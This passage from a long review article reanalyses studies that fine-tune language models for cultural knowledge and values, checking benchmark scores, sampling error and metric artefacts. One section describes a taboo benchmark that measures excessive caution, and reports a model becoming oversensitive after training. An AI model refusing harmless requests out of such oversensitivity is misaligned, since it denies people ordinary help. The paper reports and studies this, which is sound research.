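| Gemma2 9B | 83.20 | 83.40 | 52.38 | 67.44 |
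| Mistral-0.3 7B | 76.60 | 78.40 | 44.84 | 61.11 |
| OLMo 7B | 67.00 | 70.20 | 37.30 | 46.83 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 83.20 | 89.80 | 61.90 | 71.43 |
| Qwen2 72B | 89.20 | 90.80 | 65.08 | 73.98 |

All the scores rose after training. The gains on CulturalBench were 9 to 20 points, and the tuned Qwen2 7B scored higher than the untuned Qwen2 72B, a model ten times its size. The gains on CANDLE were much less even. Qwen2 7B gained about 10 points and Gemma2 9B about 0.2, which would be one question if the test had 500.

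A different set of questions of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

and the score usually lies within two standard errors of what a very long test would show.

The CulturalBench test almost certainly used 252 questions. Of the 16 scores in Pham and colleagues' main comparison, which includes GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, 13 match a whole number of correct answers out of 252. For example, 47.62% is 120 correct answers and 67.46% is 170. Two other scores are off by 0.02 percentage points, which could be careless rounding. The third is the most important score in the column, the best model's 73.98%. The nearest possible scores with 252 questions are 73.81% and 74.21%, so that figure is probably slightly wrong. One of the two additional scores from the side experiment with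 Magpie, 62.05%, doesn't fit 252 questions either.

One standard error on 252 questions is about 3 points. For the difference between two scores it is about 4 points, and usually less when both models answer the same questions. All seven gains on CulturalBench are more than twice that, and Qwen2 7B's is more than four times as large. The choice of questions is therefore an unlikely explanation for the improvement. On CANDLE, the gains of Qwen2 7B and the two Llamas are also too large to put down to chance, but those of the other four models are not. (These errors do not cover differences between training runs, and Pham and colleagues describe only one run for each model.)

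### CANDLE as training data and as a test

The CANDLE results have a further problem because the training mix included CANDLE's own training set. Nguyen and colleagues describe no training questions for their quiz, so Pham and colleagues probably trained on the web sentences, which would be a much less serious problem than training on test questions.

However, GPT-3 did better on the quiz when Nguyen and colleagues gave it the two most relevant statements from CANDLE with each question. Its score rose from 77.0% to 81.4%, or by 22 questions. A model that learned such facts in training would also gain true and useful knowledge, but that knowledge would come from CANDLE rather than from the generated instructions.

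However, Gemma2 and Mistral hardly improved on the quiz after training on the same sentences, so including CANDLE in the training mix does not guarantee a higher score. Both gained at least 15 points on CulturalBench, whose questions came from people's own experience. Those gains are better evidence than the quiz scores that the mix as a whole helped the models answer cultural questions.

### EtiCor and the habit of answering "acceptable"

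Pham and colleagues report EtiCor results for four of the seven models. All four improved in every region outside the West, by 0.9 to 14.4 points. The gains were smallest in India, at no more than 4.3 points. In North America and Europe, three models lost 0.4 to 2.0 points. The fourth, Qwen2 7B, rose from 84.84 to 87.77 in their table, although they write that its score fell.

They interpret the results as greater awareness of non-Western cultures at a slight cost in the West. The measure they use, F1, allows a less flattering interpretation. It combines precision *P*, the share of statements the model calls acceptable that really are, with recall *R*, the share of acceptable statements that it finds:

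F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A program that answers "acceptable" to every statement has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of acceptable statements in the test. For East Asia that share is 4,218 out of 7,432, or 56.8%, so the program's F1 is 72.4. A program that chose each answer by coin toss would score about 53. Neither program uses any knowledge of East Asian manners, and the first scores 19 points higher because it answers "acceptable" more often.

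The table compares the first of these programs with three real models. The comparison assumes that Pham and colleagues used the whole collection and computed F1 the same way as Dwivedi and colleagues.

| Region | Always "acceptable" | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1 8B, before → after | Qwen2 72B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 71.5 | 74.81 | 60.90 → 71.35 | 69.18 → 78.08 |
| India | 68.2 | 59.80 | 67.73 → 69.98 | 77.85 → 78.77 |
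| Middle East and Africa | 72.7 | 78.16 | 59.53 → 72.98 | 76.05 → 78.97 |
| North America and Europe | 81.5 | 79.96 | 85.35 → 83.37 | 86.57 → 85.37 |
| East Asia | 72.4 | 54.33 | 63.70 → 72.73 | 76.05 → 78.59 |

After training, Llama-3.1 8B scores within two points of the program that always answers "acceptable" in all five regions. Its large gains in Latin America, the Middle East and East Asia, and its loss in the West, are what one would expect if the training had mainly made it more likely to answer "acceptable". The scores do not prove this, because a model that evaluates each statement carefully can get the same F1. Pham and colleagues do not publish the share of statements that each model called acceptable, which would show whether this happened.

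The tuned Qwen2 72B beats the program by 4 to 11 points in every region, so it must be able to distinguish some good manners from bad. But it could already do this before the training, except in Latin America, so EtiCor adds only a little evidence for CultureInstruct.

### The 13% lead over GPT-4o

Pham and colleagues' best-known result is that the tuned Qwen2 72B outperforms GPT-4o by 13.07% on average. This is the mean of seven relative leads, one each for CANDLE, CulturalBench and the five EtiCor regions. On CulturalBench, the tuned model scores 73.98 and GPT-4o scores 73.00, a relative lead of 1.3%. The table below also gives the same model's lead before any cultural training.

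| Test | Untuned Qwen2 72B's lead over GPT-4o | Tuned Qwen2 72B's lead over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| CANDLE | −0.2% | 1.6% |
| CulturalBench | −10.8% | 1.3% |
| EtiCor, Latin America | −7.5% | 4.4% |
| EtiCor, India | 30.2% | 31.7% |
| EtiCor, Middle East and Africa | −2.7% | 1.0% |
| EtiCor, North America and Europe | 8.3% | 6.8% |
| EtiCor, East Asia | 40.0% | 44.7% |
| **Mean** | **8.2%** | **13.1%** |

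India and East Asia account for about 84% of the total lead over GPT-4o, and without them the mean lead is 3.0%. The untuned model was already 8.2% ahead of GPT-4o, so well over half of the overall lead is not due to CultureInstruct.

GPT-4o's scores in East Asia and India are also hard to believe. Its 54.33 in East Asia is about what random guessing would get. In 2023, Dwivedi and colleagues measured GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, at 67 in East Asia and 64 in India, above GPT-4o in both. GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 in the other three regions, and it seems unlikely that the newer model would be worse on manners in only these two. GPT-4o Mini also scores low in both (51.99 and 58.45), which suggests a common cause, such as the wording of the prompt, the way Pham and colleagues read the replies, or a tendency in both models to avoid calling things acceptable. On the assumptions above, the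 program that always answers "acceptable" would beat GPT-4o by about 7.5% on average across the five regions.

The results also depend on how the tests are averaged. EtiCor counts five times in the average, and the other two tests count once each. If each test counted once, the tuned model's lead would be 6.9% and the untuned model's would be 0.9%.

On CulturalBench, the tuned model leads GPT-4o by 0.98 points, which is two or three questions out of 252. In the most favourable case, the tuned model got three questions right that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o got none right that the tuned model missed. Even then, if the two models were equally good, all three questions would favour the tuned model by chance one time in eight. On CANDLE, the lead is about seven questions out of 500, which is also within the sampling error.

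The comparison with the untuned model is more informative than the comparison with GPT-4o. Excluding India and East Asia, tuning moved Qwen2 72B from an average of 2.6% behind GPT-4o to 3.0% ahead. Most of that change comes from CulturalBench and from EtiCor's Latin American statements. The result is respectable for an open model, but it is better described as about level with GPT-4o than as a 13% lead.

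### How the models of 2026 do

All the models in this comparison date from 2024, and GPT-4o is now far behind the best systems, so matching it is little evidence that cultural training would help a current model. Yao and colleagues came closest to testing this on newer models. In their experiment with Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3, training on a sample of CultureInstruct lowered scores on the hard version of CulturalBench.

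Scores on multiple-choice tests like these have less and less room to improve. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026) reports on a competition built on BLEnD, in which the best entry answered 98.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a strong general model used as a baseline, still showed the old gap between countries, scoring 97% on questions about the United Kingdom and 77% on those about Ethiopia. The two best entries scored 97% and 99% on Ethiopia.

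According to *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), a paper by one of the competing teams, the organisers provided no training data so that systems could not simply memorise the test. But BLEnD has been public since 2024, so a model may have seen its answers in pretraining. A system can also rule out a wrong answer by recognising where it comes from, because each of the four options stands for a different country or region.

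Newer tests that use images are much harder. On *CulturalMenuBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about the world's cuisines, GPT-5 set to reason at length scored highest, at 57.1%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Claude 4.6 and the open model Kimi K2.6 both scored 56.1%. When the models chose the wrong cuisine, they picked a related one no more often than chance would predict. A person who knows food would be more likely to mistake a Thai dish for a Lao one than for a Mexican one, so the models may have been guessing in many of these cases.

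*PUMA* (2026) tests models on Polish images and documents, and scores on it are rising quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 61.7, and its newer Claude Fable 5 averaged 78.0. Both scored lowest on images of contemporary Polish life (36 and 62) and much higher on geography (62 and 85). This fits the idea behind BLEnD that everyday habits are harder for models than subjects with plenty of written material. But a model can also fail because it misreads the image, so these scores do not measure cultural knowledge alone.

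The best models can still fail written questions that experts choose carefully. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 103 prompts in Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic and grade the answers of three frontier models. The graders gave points for required content and deducted them for errors, such as invented proverbs. The deductions typically exceeded the points earned. The researchers had tried each prompt on a model beforehand and revised or dropped those it answered perfectly, so the low scores do not measure how often an Egyptian user would get a bad answer. The models did better on the Egyptian prompts than on the Iraqi ones, but different people graded the two sets, and Abdoli and colleagues warn that the two groups may have differed in strictness.

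Frontier models' remaining weaknesses are in dialect, pictures and unwritten habits. CultureInstruct offers little help with these because it contains only English text, and only a small share of it is about social life.

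## Whether a higher score means new knowledge, better recall or practice with the test format

Training on CultureInstruct raised seven models' scores on CulturalBench by 9 to 20 points, but the scores don't show what changed in the models. Suppose a model fails a question about how Singaporeans reserve seats, then answers it correctly after training. It may have learned from the training data that people leave a packet of tissues on the table, which would be new knowledge. It may have already learned this fact in pretraining but failed to produce it when asked, in which case the training improved its recall. Or practice with the test format may have made it better at picking one of four options, whatever the subject.

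The three explanations predict different results when researchers change the test or the training data:

| Explanation | New question format | Cultures absent from the training data | Control training without curated cultural content |
|---|---|---|---|
| New knowledge | Gain remains | No gain | No gain |
| Better recall | Gain remains, at least in part | Some gain | Some gain, if the control gives practice in the language or in retrieving facts |
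| Format practice | Gain disappears | Same gain | Same gain, if the control has the test's format |

### Facts that a model has learned but can't produce

A model can learn a fact and still fail to give it in a new format, which makes the first column of predictions less clear-cut. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) showed this in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* by training two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, on the same 1,000 new facts about invented countries, all written as "The capital of X is Y". One copy had earlier been trained on other facts in five forms, including questions and dialogues, while the other had been trained only on statements. Both could complete the original sentences with almost perfect accuracy. On a list entry such as "- Capital of X:", a format that was in neither copy's training, the first copy gave the right capital for 97.7% of the facts and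 the second for none.

The practice helped even when its content was false. After practising on countries paired with the wrong capitals, the model got 63.9% of the list entries about the new facts right, compared with 90.0% after practising on currencies. A dataset could therefore raise a knowledge score without containing any true facts about the subject. The effect also appeared in models of up to 1.5 billion weights, though list entries and sentences are much more alike than quizzes and conversations.

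Large models also store many facts that they can't readily recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it in the Wikipedia passage it came from. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of 2,150 facts, but they failed to recall 25 to 33% without reasoning first. The gap between facts from popular and rarely read pages was only a few percentage points for storage, but often more than 25 points for recall. Many facts about small countries probably come from rarely read pages. But customs that nobody has described on Wikipedia may be missing from the models altogether, and the models in most cultural experiments are much smaller and store less.

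Studies of cultural material have found similar evidence. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 open models on the mythologies of ten cultures. The models chose the right figure from ten options 67% of the time but named it unaided only 26% of the time, although guessing would score about 10% in both cases. On Roman myths, 49% of their wrong choices were the Greek counterpart. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models answered local questions better when the prompt named the culture. Adding one word from that culture closed much of the gap. A single word can hardly contain the answers, so the models must have known many of them already.

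Fine-tuning can add facts too. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions that it reliably answered and 8,000 that it never got right. The model learned the question format in the first one or two passes through the data. It learned the new facts later, eventually answering about 95% of the questions it had never got right. It was tested on the same questions it had trained on, so this is evidence of memorisation, not of an ability to use the facts elsewhere. Meanwhile, its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 points.

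Researchers can find out how much of a gain is new knowledge by questioning the model before training it. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) did this with 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, and the models got only 4 to 6% right before training. The same check on a sample of CultureInstruct would show how much of it was new to Qwen2 or Llama.

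### Twelve examples from the wrong country

*Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that practice with the test format raises scores, though the researchers interpret their results differently. They used ArabCulture, a set of about 3,200 statements about life in 13 Arab countries, each with one correct ending and two wrong ones. They trained models on only 12 examples from one country, using DITTO, a method that teaches a model to prefer given examples to its own output, and then tested the models on all 13 countries.

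Examples from Arab countries raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on multiple-choice questions by an average of 17.6 points from 51.7%, and Gemma-2-9B's by 22.8 points from 34.6%. Almheiri and colleagues conclude that cultural knowledge transfers between Arab countries. But 12 examples from the United States, which can't teach a model much about weddings in Yemen, raised Qwen's score to 69.9%, and 12 from the Indonesian province of Aceh raised it to 67.2%, compared with an average of 69.2% for the Arab examples. Gemma started at about the level of guessing, so it probably had trouble with the format itself. The two models built for Arabic started at about 70% and gained around one point or less.

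On a second test, in which the models had to complete the statement, DITTO raised Qwen's and Gemma's scores by less than one point. This is also consistent with practice with the test format, but the test may be too insensitive to detect improvement. All four models began at 32 to 36%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three endings. This includes ALLaM, which scored 69.9% on the multiple-choice version.

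Gains of 20 points can therefore come from very little cultural material. CultureInstruct's gains could plausibly come from practice with the test format, since multiple-choice questions are one of its seven task types. Format practice is a less convincing explanation for Qwen2 72B, which already scored 65% on CulturalBench and still gained 9 points. Testing models on the same questions with and without answer options would help to settle this. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) presents such a test, with 296 questions about the Igbo of Nigeria.

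### An Arabic control

In *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026) trained models only on open questions and tested them with multiple choice, so the training gave no practice in choosing options. They wanted to know whether cultural training helps models understand proverbs and idioms, and whether training on proverbs and idioms helps with cultural knowledge. They used two models built for Arabic, ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B, and two multilingual ones, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

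Attia and colleagues used six datasets covering culture, proverbs, idioms and poetry. For training, they took 1,000 cultural examples each from ArabCulture and Palm (which covers 22 countries), 1,000 explanations of poems from FannOrFlop and 800 explanations of proverbs from Jawaher. They tested the models on AraDiCE's 180 cultural questions about six countries, 198 other proverbs from Jawaher and Kinayat's 150 Egyptian idioms. As a control, they trained the models on 980 exam questions about Arabic language and grammar from ArabicMMLU. The table shows the change on AraDiCE in percentage points, averaged over three orders of the answer options.

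| Training data | ALLaM | Fanar | Qwen3 | Llama-3.1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (score in %) | 75.4 | 68.7 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 61.6 |
| Palm (culture) | −3.7 | +0.6 | +1.7 | +2.8 | +0.3 |
| ArabCulture (culture) | −0.4 | 0.0 | +1.5 | −2.8 | −0.4 |
| Jawaher (proverbs) | −1.3 | +0.4 | +0.9 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| FannOrFlop (poetry) | −1.9 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Grammar control | +3.0 | +0.6 | +3.5 | +2.6 | +2.4 |

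Neither cultural set reliably raised the cultural score, while the grammar control raised it in all four models, by 2.41 points on average. Attia and colleagues suggest that the models' general command of Arabic limits their AraDiCE scores more than their knowledge of Arab culture does. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) supports this idea. Across 13 places and roughly 80 models, it found that local languages usually gave better access to local knowledge, but that weak command of the language often hid this advantage. The control's success is still a little surprising, because it teaches Modern Standard Arabic and AraDiCE's questions are in dialect. The control also contains some cultural content, since Arabic speakers wrote its questions.

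The control's gain of 2.41 points is only about four questions out of 180, and Attia and colleagues give no confidence interval for it. The intervals for proverb and poetry training on the same test extend about 1.5 points either side of the estimate. If the control's interval is similar, its gain is probably real. However, the untrained Fanar's score ranged from 63.9% to 72.2% when only the order of the answer options changed. Comparing models under the same orders removes some of this noise.

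The cultural sets failed, but fine-tuning may still be able to add cultural facts. A thousand examples about 13 or 22 countries will contain few of the answers to 180 questions, so even a model that memorised them all would gain little. The failure is stronger evidence against the idea that a modest amount of cultural training makes a model's other cultural knowledge easier to recall. Training on all 3,482 ArabCulture examples left the mean only 0.3 points above that of the untrained models. Pham and colleagues' models had much more opportunity to learn new facts, because CultureInstruct is more than a hundred times larger and they trained adapters of rank 128 or 256, while Attia and colleagues used rank 4.

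The models built for Arabic tended to get worse. After training on Palm, ALLaM lost 3.7 points on proverbs and Fanar lost 3.0, while Llama gained 3.2 and Qwen gained 1.7. Attia and colleagues suggest that the Arabic models had already learned most of this material and that a narrow dataset added noise. Both Arabic models started at about 90%, which left little room for improvement but doesn't explain a loss. Each model's loss was statistically significant in one of three runs. Across the study, 5 of 72 such tests were significant, and chance would produce 3 or 4.

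Attia and colleagues found only one significant pooled effect, a gain of 2.33 points on idioms after poetry training (p = 0.021). They tested eight pooled effects, so if none were real, at least one result this strong would still appear about one time in six. They also cite the control, whose idiom score fell by 2.4 points, as evidence that the poems' content mattered. But the control's idiom scores are consistent with a test of 325 questions, not the 150 used for the other models, so the two results may not be comparable. Its AraDiCE scores are consistent with the same 180 questions used for the other models.

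### The form of the data

If training on grammar can raise a cultural score, the form of a dataset may matter as well as its subject. Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, examined 9 Arabic, 10 Japanese and 13 Chinese datasets, ranging from cultural questions to news and finance. They measured how varied the wording was, how rich the vocabulary was, how similar the examples were in meaning and how clearly the examples fell into groups. For each language, they combined these measures into three scores by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the measures that vary most across the datasets. The first score mainly reflects meaning, the second mainly reflects variety of wording and vocabulary, and what the third reflects depends on the language.

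They then trained a Llama, a Mistral and a DeepSeek model on each dataset and correlated the scores with the results of cultural tests:

- **Knowledge**: Llama did better on an Arabic test after training on datasets with a high meaning score (a correlation of 0.85), but Mistral did worse on a Japanese one (−0.68).
- **Values**: The variety score went with better results for DeepSeek in Arabic (0.78) and Llama in Japanese (0.73), and the meaning score for DeepSeek in Chinese (0.69).
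- **Norms**: The meaning score went with better results for Mistral in Chinese (0.77), and the third score for Llama (0.62).

These are among the strongest of roughly 260 correlations, each based on 9 to 13 datasets. About 13 of the 260 would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance, so each one is weak evidence on its own.

In a second, better-controlled experiment, Masoud and colleagues compared examples that ranked high or low on a score with equally many random examples from the same dataset. In Japanese, examples with a high meaning score beat the random ones in 8 of 15 comparisons and lost in 1. In Arabic, examples that ranked high on the third score won 9 comparisons and lost 2, but those that ranked low won 8 and lost 3. Since both groups did better than random examples, the score can't be a simple measure of quality.

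The results also depended heavily on the model. Among the Chinese datasets, the same selection from COIG-PC produced Llama's largest improvement and Mistral's largest decline. If the gains came mainly from new knowledge, the same examples should help both models, unless the models differ a great deal in what they already know. However, the Chinese subsets were small, and Masoud and colleagues treat those results as exploratory.

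### Knowing a taboo and respecting it

A model can also state a fact when asked and still ignore it when it matters. In China, giving a man a green hat implies that his wife is unfaithful. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,021 such taboos from 77 countries and territories and tests models with three sets of questions. Knowledge questions are direct, such as whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat. Trap questions embed the taboo in an innocent request, such as one for help wrapping the hat. The third set tests for excessive caution, for instance with a question about giving a green hat to a Saudi, which is fine.

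In English, Qwen3-8B recognised 92% of the taboos but both recognised and respected only 29%. GPT-4o-mini recognised 95% and respected 27%. The recognition figures may be too high, because a model can guess the answers to yes-or-no questions. Even so, missing knowledge can't explain most of the failures in conversation.

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on trap questions with good answers. The share of trap questions on which it broke a taboo fell from 0.675 to 0.220, but its accuracy on direct questions also fell, from 0.756 to 0.690. They conclude that the model had become oversensitive and reacted to certain words without considering the culture. That is plausible, but lost knowledge could also explain the drop in accuracy.

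To counter this, He and colleagues added questions based on 50 items from the World Values Survey. With the mixed data, the share of taboos that Qwen3-8B both recognised and respected in English rose from 29% to 75%, while the share it recognised rose only from 92% to 97%. New knowledge can therefore account for very little of the improvement. Better recall could explain it, but so could practice with the format, because the training and test sets both used innocent-looking questions that hid a problem. He and colleagues removed training questions that closely resembled test questions, but a model could still learn that an innocent question about a gift probably hides a problem.

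Putting the relevant norms in the prompt separates the two more cleanly, because every model then has the same knowledge available. *CultureForest* (2026) supplies the three norms that each of its questions depends on.

### Rewarding a norm instead of copying an answer

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *CultureRL* that training on examples is partly at fault. They say a model that learns to copy answers learns the norm behind them only indirectly and may fail to apply it to a new kind of question. Their alternative, CultureRL, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones.

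They first turned 62 World Values Survey questions into statements of each country's most common view, such as that adult children in Iraq have a duty to care for their parents. The model writes several answers to a question, and GPT-4o-mini compares each with the relevant statements. An answer that supports a norm gets +1, one that contradicts a norm gets −1, and an evasive or unrelated one gets 0. The program then computes how much better each answer did than the others in its group,

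Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where rᵢ is the reward of answer *i*, and makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more likely.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for nine countries, with 500 questions per country from CultureLLM's data. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on CultureLLM's questions and answers. They trained a separate model for each country and a joint model for all nine. The table gives averages over the countries. The survey score measures how similar a model's answers are to people's. The Hofstede distance measures how far a model is from published national scores on another values questionnaire (lower is better). In the moderation test, models must detect offensive or biased text in the countries' languages.

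| Training | Survey score | Hofstede distance | Moderation (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 245.9 | 41.2 |
| Copied answers, one country | 75.9 | 163.5 | 42.7 |
| CultureRL, one country | 79.5 | 120.0 | 48.3 |
| Copied answers, all countries | 79.5 | 135.0 | 42.1 |
| CultureRL, all countries | 82.8 | 117.7 | 48.2 |

CultureRL did better than the model trained to copy answers on all three tests. The survey result is the least informative, because the rewards came from the same survey. On moderation, which is a different task, copying answers gained only 1 or 2 points, while CultureRL gained about 7. This supports the claim that training with rewards teaches something more general, although that may be more a readiness to give a definite answer than an understanding of norms. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because CultureRL learned from norm statements and GPT-4o-mini's judgements,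 which the copying model didn't have.

The model trained to copy answers from all nine countries also matched people's survey answers better than the one trained on the target country's answers alone, 79.5 against 75.9. Answers from eight other countries can't contain much about Iraqi values, so part of the gain probably comes from practice with survey questions. The joint model would have had more of that practice because it trained on nine times as much data.

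Zhao and colleagues also give examples in which both models choose the typical Iraqi or Turkish answer to a survey question but behave differently in open conversation. Asked whether someone who has cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care or funeral, the Iraqi CultureRL model answers yes and appeals to family duty. The model that copied answers calls the matter complex and lists considerations. This is the result one would expect from format practice, because the second model gives the Iraqi view in the survey but not in conversation. In a broader comparison on 100 open questions, GPT-4o preferred CultureRL's answers for most countries, but it judged them against statements from the same survey used for the rewards.

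## Stated values: matching a country's answers and keeping countries apart

A model's survey answers don't always carry over to open conversation, as the CultureRL experiments showed. Researchers still test stated values mostly with surveys, as Pham and colleagues did. Their four models moved closer to people's answers in all four countries tested. But a model can move closer to a country's answers without learning anything about the country, and training on survey answers can make a model give similar answers for every country.

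### GlobalOpinionQA and Jensen–Shannon divergence

Pham and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. It has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. One question is whether men make better business executives than women. For each question, the researchers compare the model's probability for each option with the share of people in a country who chose it.

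If *p*ᵢ is the share of people who chose option *i*, *q*ᵢ is the model's probability for it, and *m*ᵢ is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ).

Its highest value is 1, when the two sets of answers have no option in common. Durmus and colleagues use its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance. Suppose that 50% of people choose the first of three answers, 30% the second and 20% the third:

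| The model's answers | Divergence | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Always the second | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Always the third | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Each equally often | 0.025 | 0.16 |

On questions that divide people, a model that spreads its answers evenly scores far better than one that always gives the country's most common answer, even though answering evenly requires no knowledge of the country. A model can therefore lower its divergence on these questions just by spreading its answers more evenly. The advantage disappears when people mostly agree. If they split 80/15/5, always giving the top answer produces a divergence of 0.11, compared with 0.18 for answering evenly.

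Models tend to put too much probability on a single answer. Durmus and colleagues asked one of Anthropic's models whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, and it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose that answer.

### CultureInstruct's results in four countries

Pham and colleagues report these scores before and after training on CultureInstruct (lower is better):

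| Model | United States | Japan | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 65.50 → 55.71 | 66.08 → 59.51 | 65.62 → 56.23 | 65.12 → 59.05 |
| Qwen2 7B | 64.75 → 63.15 | 65.71 → 63.77 | 64.96 → 61.11 | 64.47 → 63.05 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 62.87 → 55.77 | 63.81 → 56.29 | 63.05 → 56.13 | 63.05 → 57.01 |
| Qwen2 72B | 61.31 → 55.67 | 66.30 → 56.62 | 65.70 → 56.01 | 65.77 → 56.96 |

They call the measure a divergence in the table and a distance in the method description. It is probably the distance multiplied by 100, because an average divergence of 0.65 would be very bad. A model would get about that if it were always certain of an answer that only 17% of people gave.

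If the scores are distances, a small loss of confidence could explain the whole improvement. Suppose people split 40/35/25 on a question and a model is completely certain of the most common answer. Its distance is 63, about where Llama-3.1 70B started. If the model becomes 97% certain and divides the other 3% between the remaining options, its distance drops to 56, about where Llama ended up, even though its top answer is the same and it has learned nothing about anyone's values. Real questions vary more than this, but in this example the measure is very sensitive to the last few percent of the model's confidence. The distance could also have fallen because the model chose more popular answers. A model that is always certain scores 63 if 40% of people share its answer and 56 if half of them do.

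The results across countries don't suggest that the models learned much about any one of them. Llama-3.1 70B's score fell by 6 to 7.5 points for each of the four countries. Qwen2 72B, which comes from a different company and started with different scores, ended within 0.4 points of Llama's score for every country. Pham and colleagues don't mention naming a country in the questions when they describe the test. If they didn't name one, they compared a single set of answers with all four populations, and those answers could get closer to all four only by moving towards what the populations have in common.

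The smaller differences are inconsistent. Llama-3.1 8B started about equally far from all four countries, but after training it was 3 to 4 points closer to Americans and Germans than to Japanese and Chinese respondents, which is the opposite of what the dataset is meant to achieve. Qwen2 72B started 4 to 5 points closer to Americans than to the others, and training reduced that gap to about one point. Four large economies are also a narrow sample for a dataset that covers 183 countries.

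### Telling learning from lower confidence

As a simple check, researchers could report how evenly a model spreads its answers before and after training, for example by their entropy, −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ. They could also include the score of a program that gives every answer option equal probability. Another check is to ask the model to answer as a Japanese person and compare its answers with those of Japanese and German respondents. If the model has learned about Japan, its answers should be closer to those of the Japanese respondents. If it has only become less confident, they should move closer to those of both groups.

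Another check is to train the same model on material without cultural content, as Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) did in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*. They had a large Llama model play both parts in everyday conversations, set in places such as a teahouse in Suzhou, and trained smaller models on the conversations and on notes about what each speaker intended. They then had each model answer 44 questions from the World Values Survey in the role of 1,000 real respondents from each of five countries.

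| Training of Llama-3.1 8B | Divergence from people's answers | Match with individual respondents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.601 | 31.6% |
| Single maths problems | 0.590 | 32.9% |
| Conversations about maths | 0.582 | 32.6% |
| Cultural conversations and intentions | 0.511 | 39.7% |

The divergence here is Kullback–Leibler, which is related to Jensen–Shannon but asymmetric. The maths conversations produced about a fifth of the improvement in divergence but hardly any of the improvement in matching individuals. So for this model, the cultural conversations clearly had an effect beyond that of further training alone.

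The results for the other six models are less convincing. Three improved by 0.005 to 0.024, similar to Llama-3.1 8B's gain from maths training, and one got slightly worse. Liu and colleagues ran the maths control only on the model that improved most. Pham and colleagues report no such control for GlobalOpinionQA, so maths training may also be able to produce some of CultureInstruct's gain.

### How the survey procedure affects the result

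How researchers ask the questions can matter more than the differences between countries. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026), Jindřich Libovický put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four open models in English, German and Czech. He varied whether the model gave only a number or reasoned first, and whether it always chose the most likely next word or sampled words according to their probabilities.

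One of his measures puts all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages the squared differences between the model's answers and a country's mean answers. By this measure, Americans and Britons differ by 0.009, and Germans and Iranians by 0.069. When a Mistral model reasoned first and sampled its words at random, it differed from Americans by 0.022, about as much as some Western countries differ from each other. When the same model, given the same prompt, always chose the most likely word, it differed from Americans by 0.188, nearly three times the gap between Germans and Iranians.

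Libovický also objects that such scores treat every question separately, although people's opinions on different questions are related. For example, those who want religion to play a larger part in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of small children should stay at home. He computed the correlation between every two questions, across respondents for people and across repeated runs for models, and measured the distance between the resulting tables of correlations. The distance between human populations was 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral's was 1.62 in the same set-up in which it had come so close to Americans on single questions, and its answers were more strongly correlated with one another than people's are. The set-up may have contributed to this, because each run was one long conversation in which the model could see its earlier answers. Even so, a model can match a country's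 average on each question and still combine opinions in ways that few people do.

Libovický recommends letting models reason before they answer, drawing dozens of samples, and using several measures. Pham and colleagues followed the older practice of reading the probabilities of the answer options directly, though they averaged over five prompts.

Another difficulty is that naming a country in the prompt can improve the average score while turning some answers into caricatures. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model how someone from Russia would answer, its replies generally moved towards those of Russians. But when asked about sex between unmarried adults, it called this morally unacceptable 73.9% of the time and acceptable 0.5% of the time, citing traditional family values and Orthodox morality. Of the Russians surveyed, about 31% called it unacceptable and 42% acceptable. Asking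 the questions in Russian without naming the country didn't make the model's answers most similar to Russians' answers.

### Cultural distinctiveness

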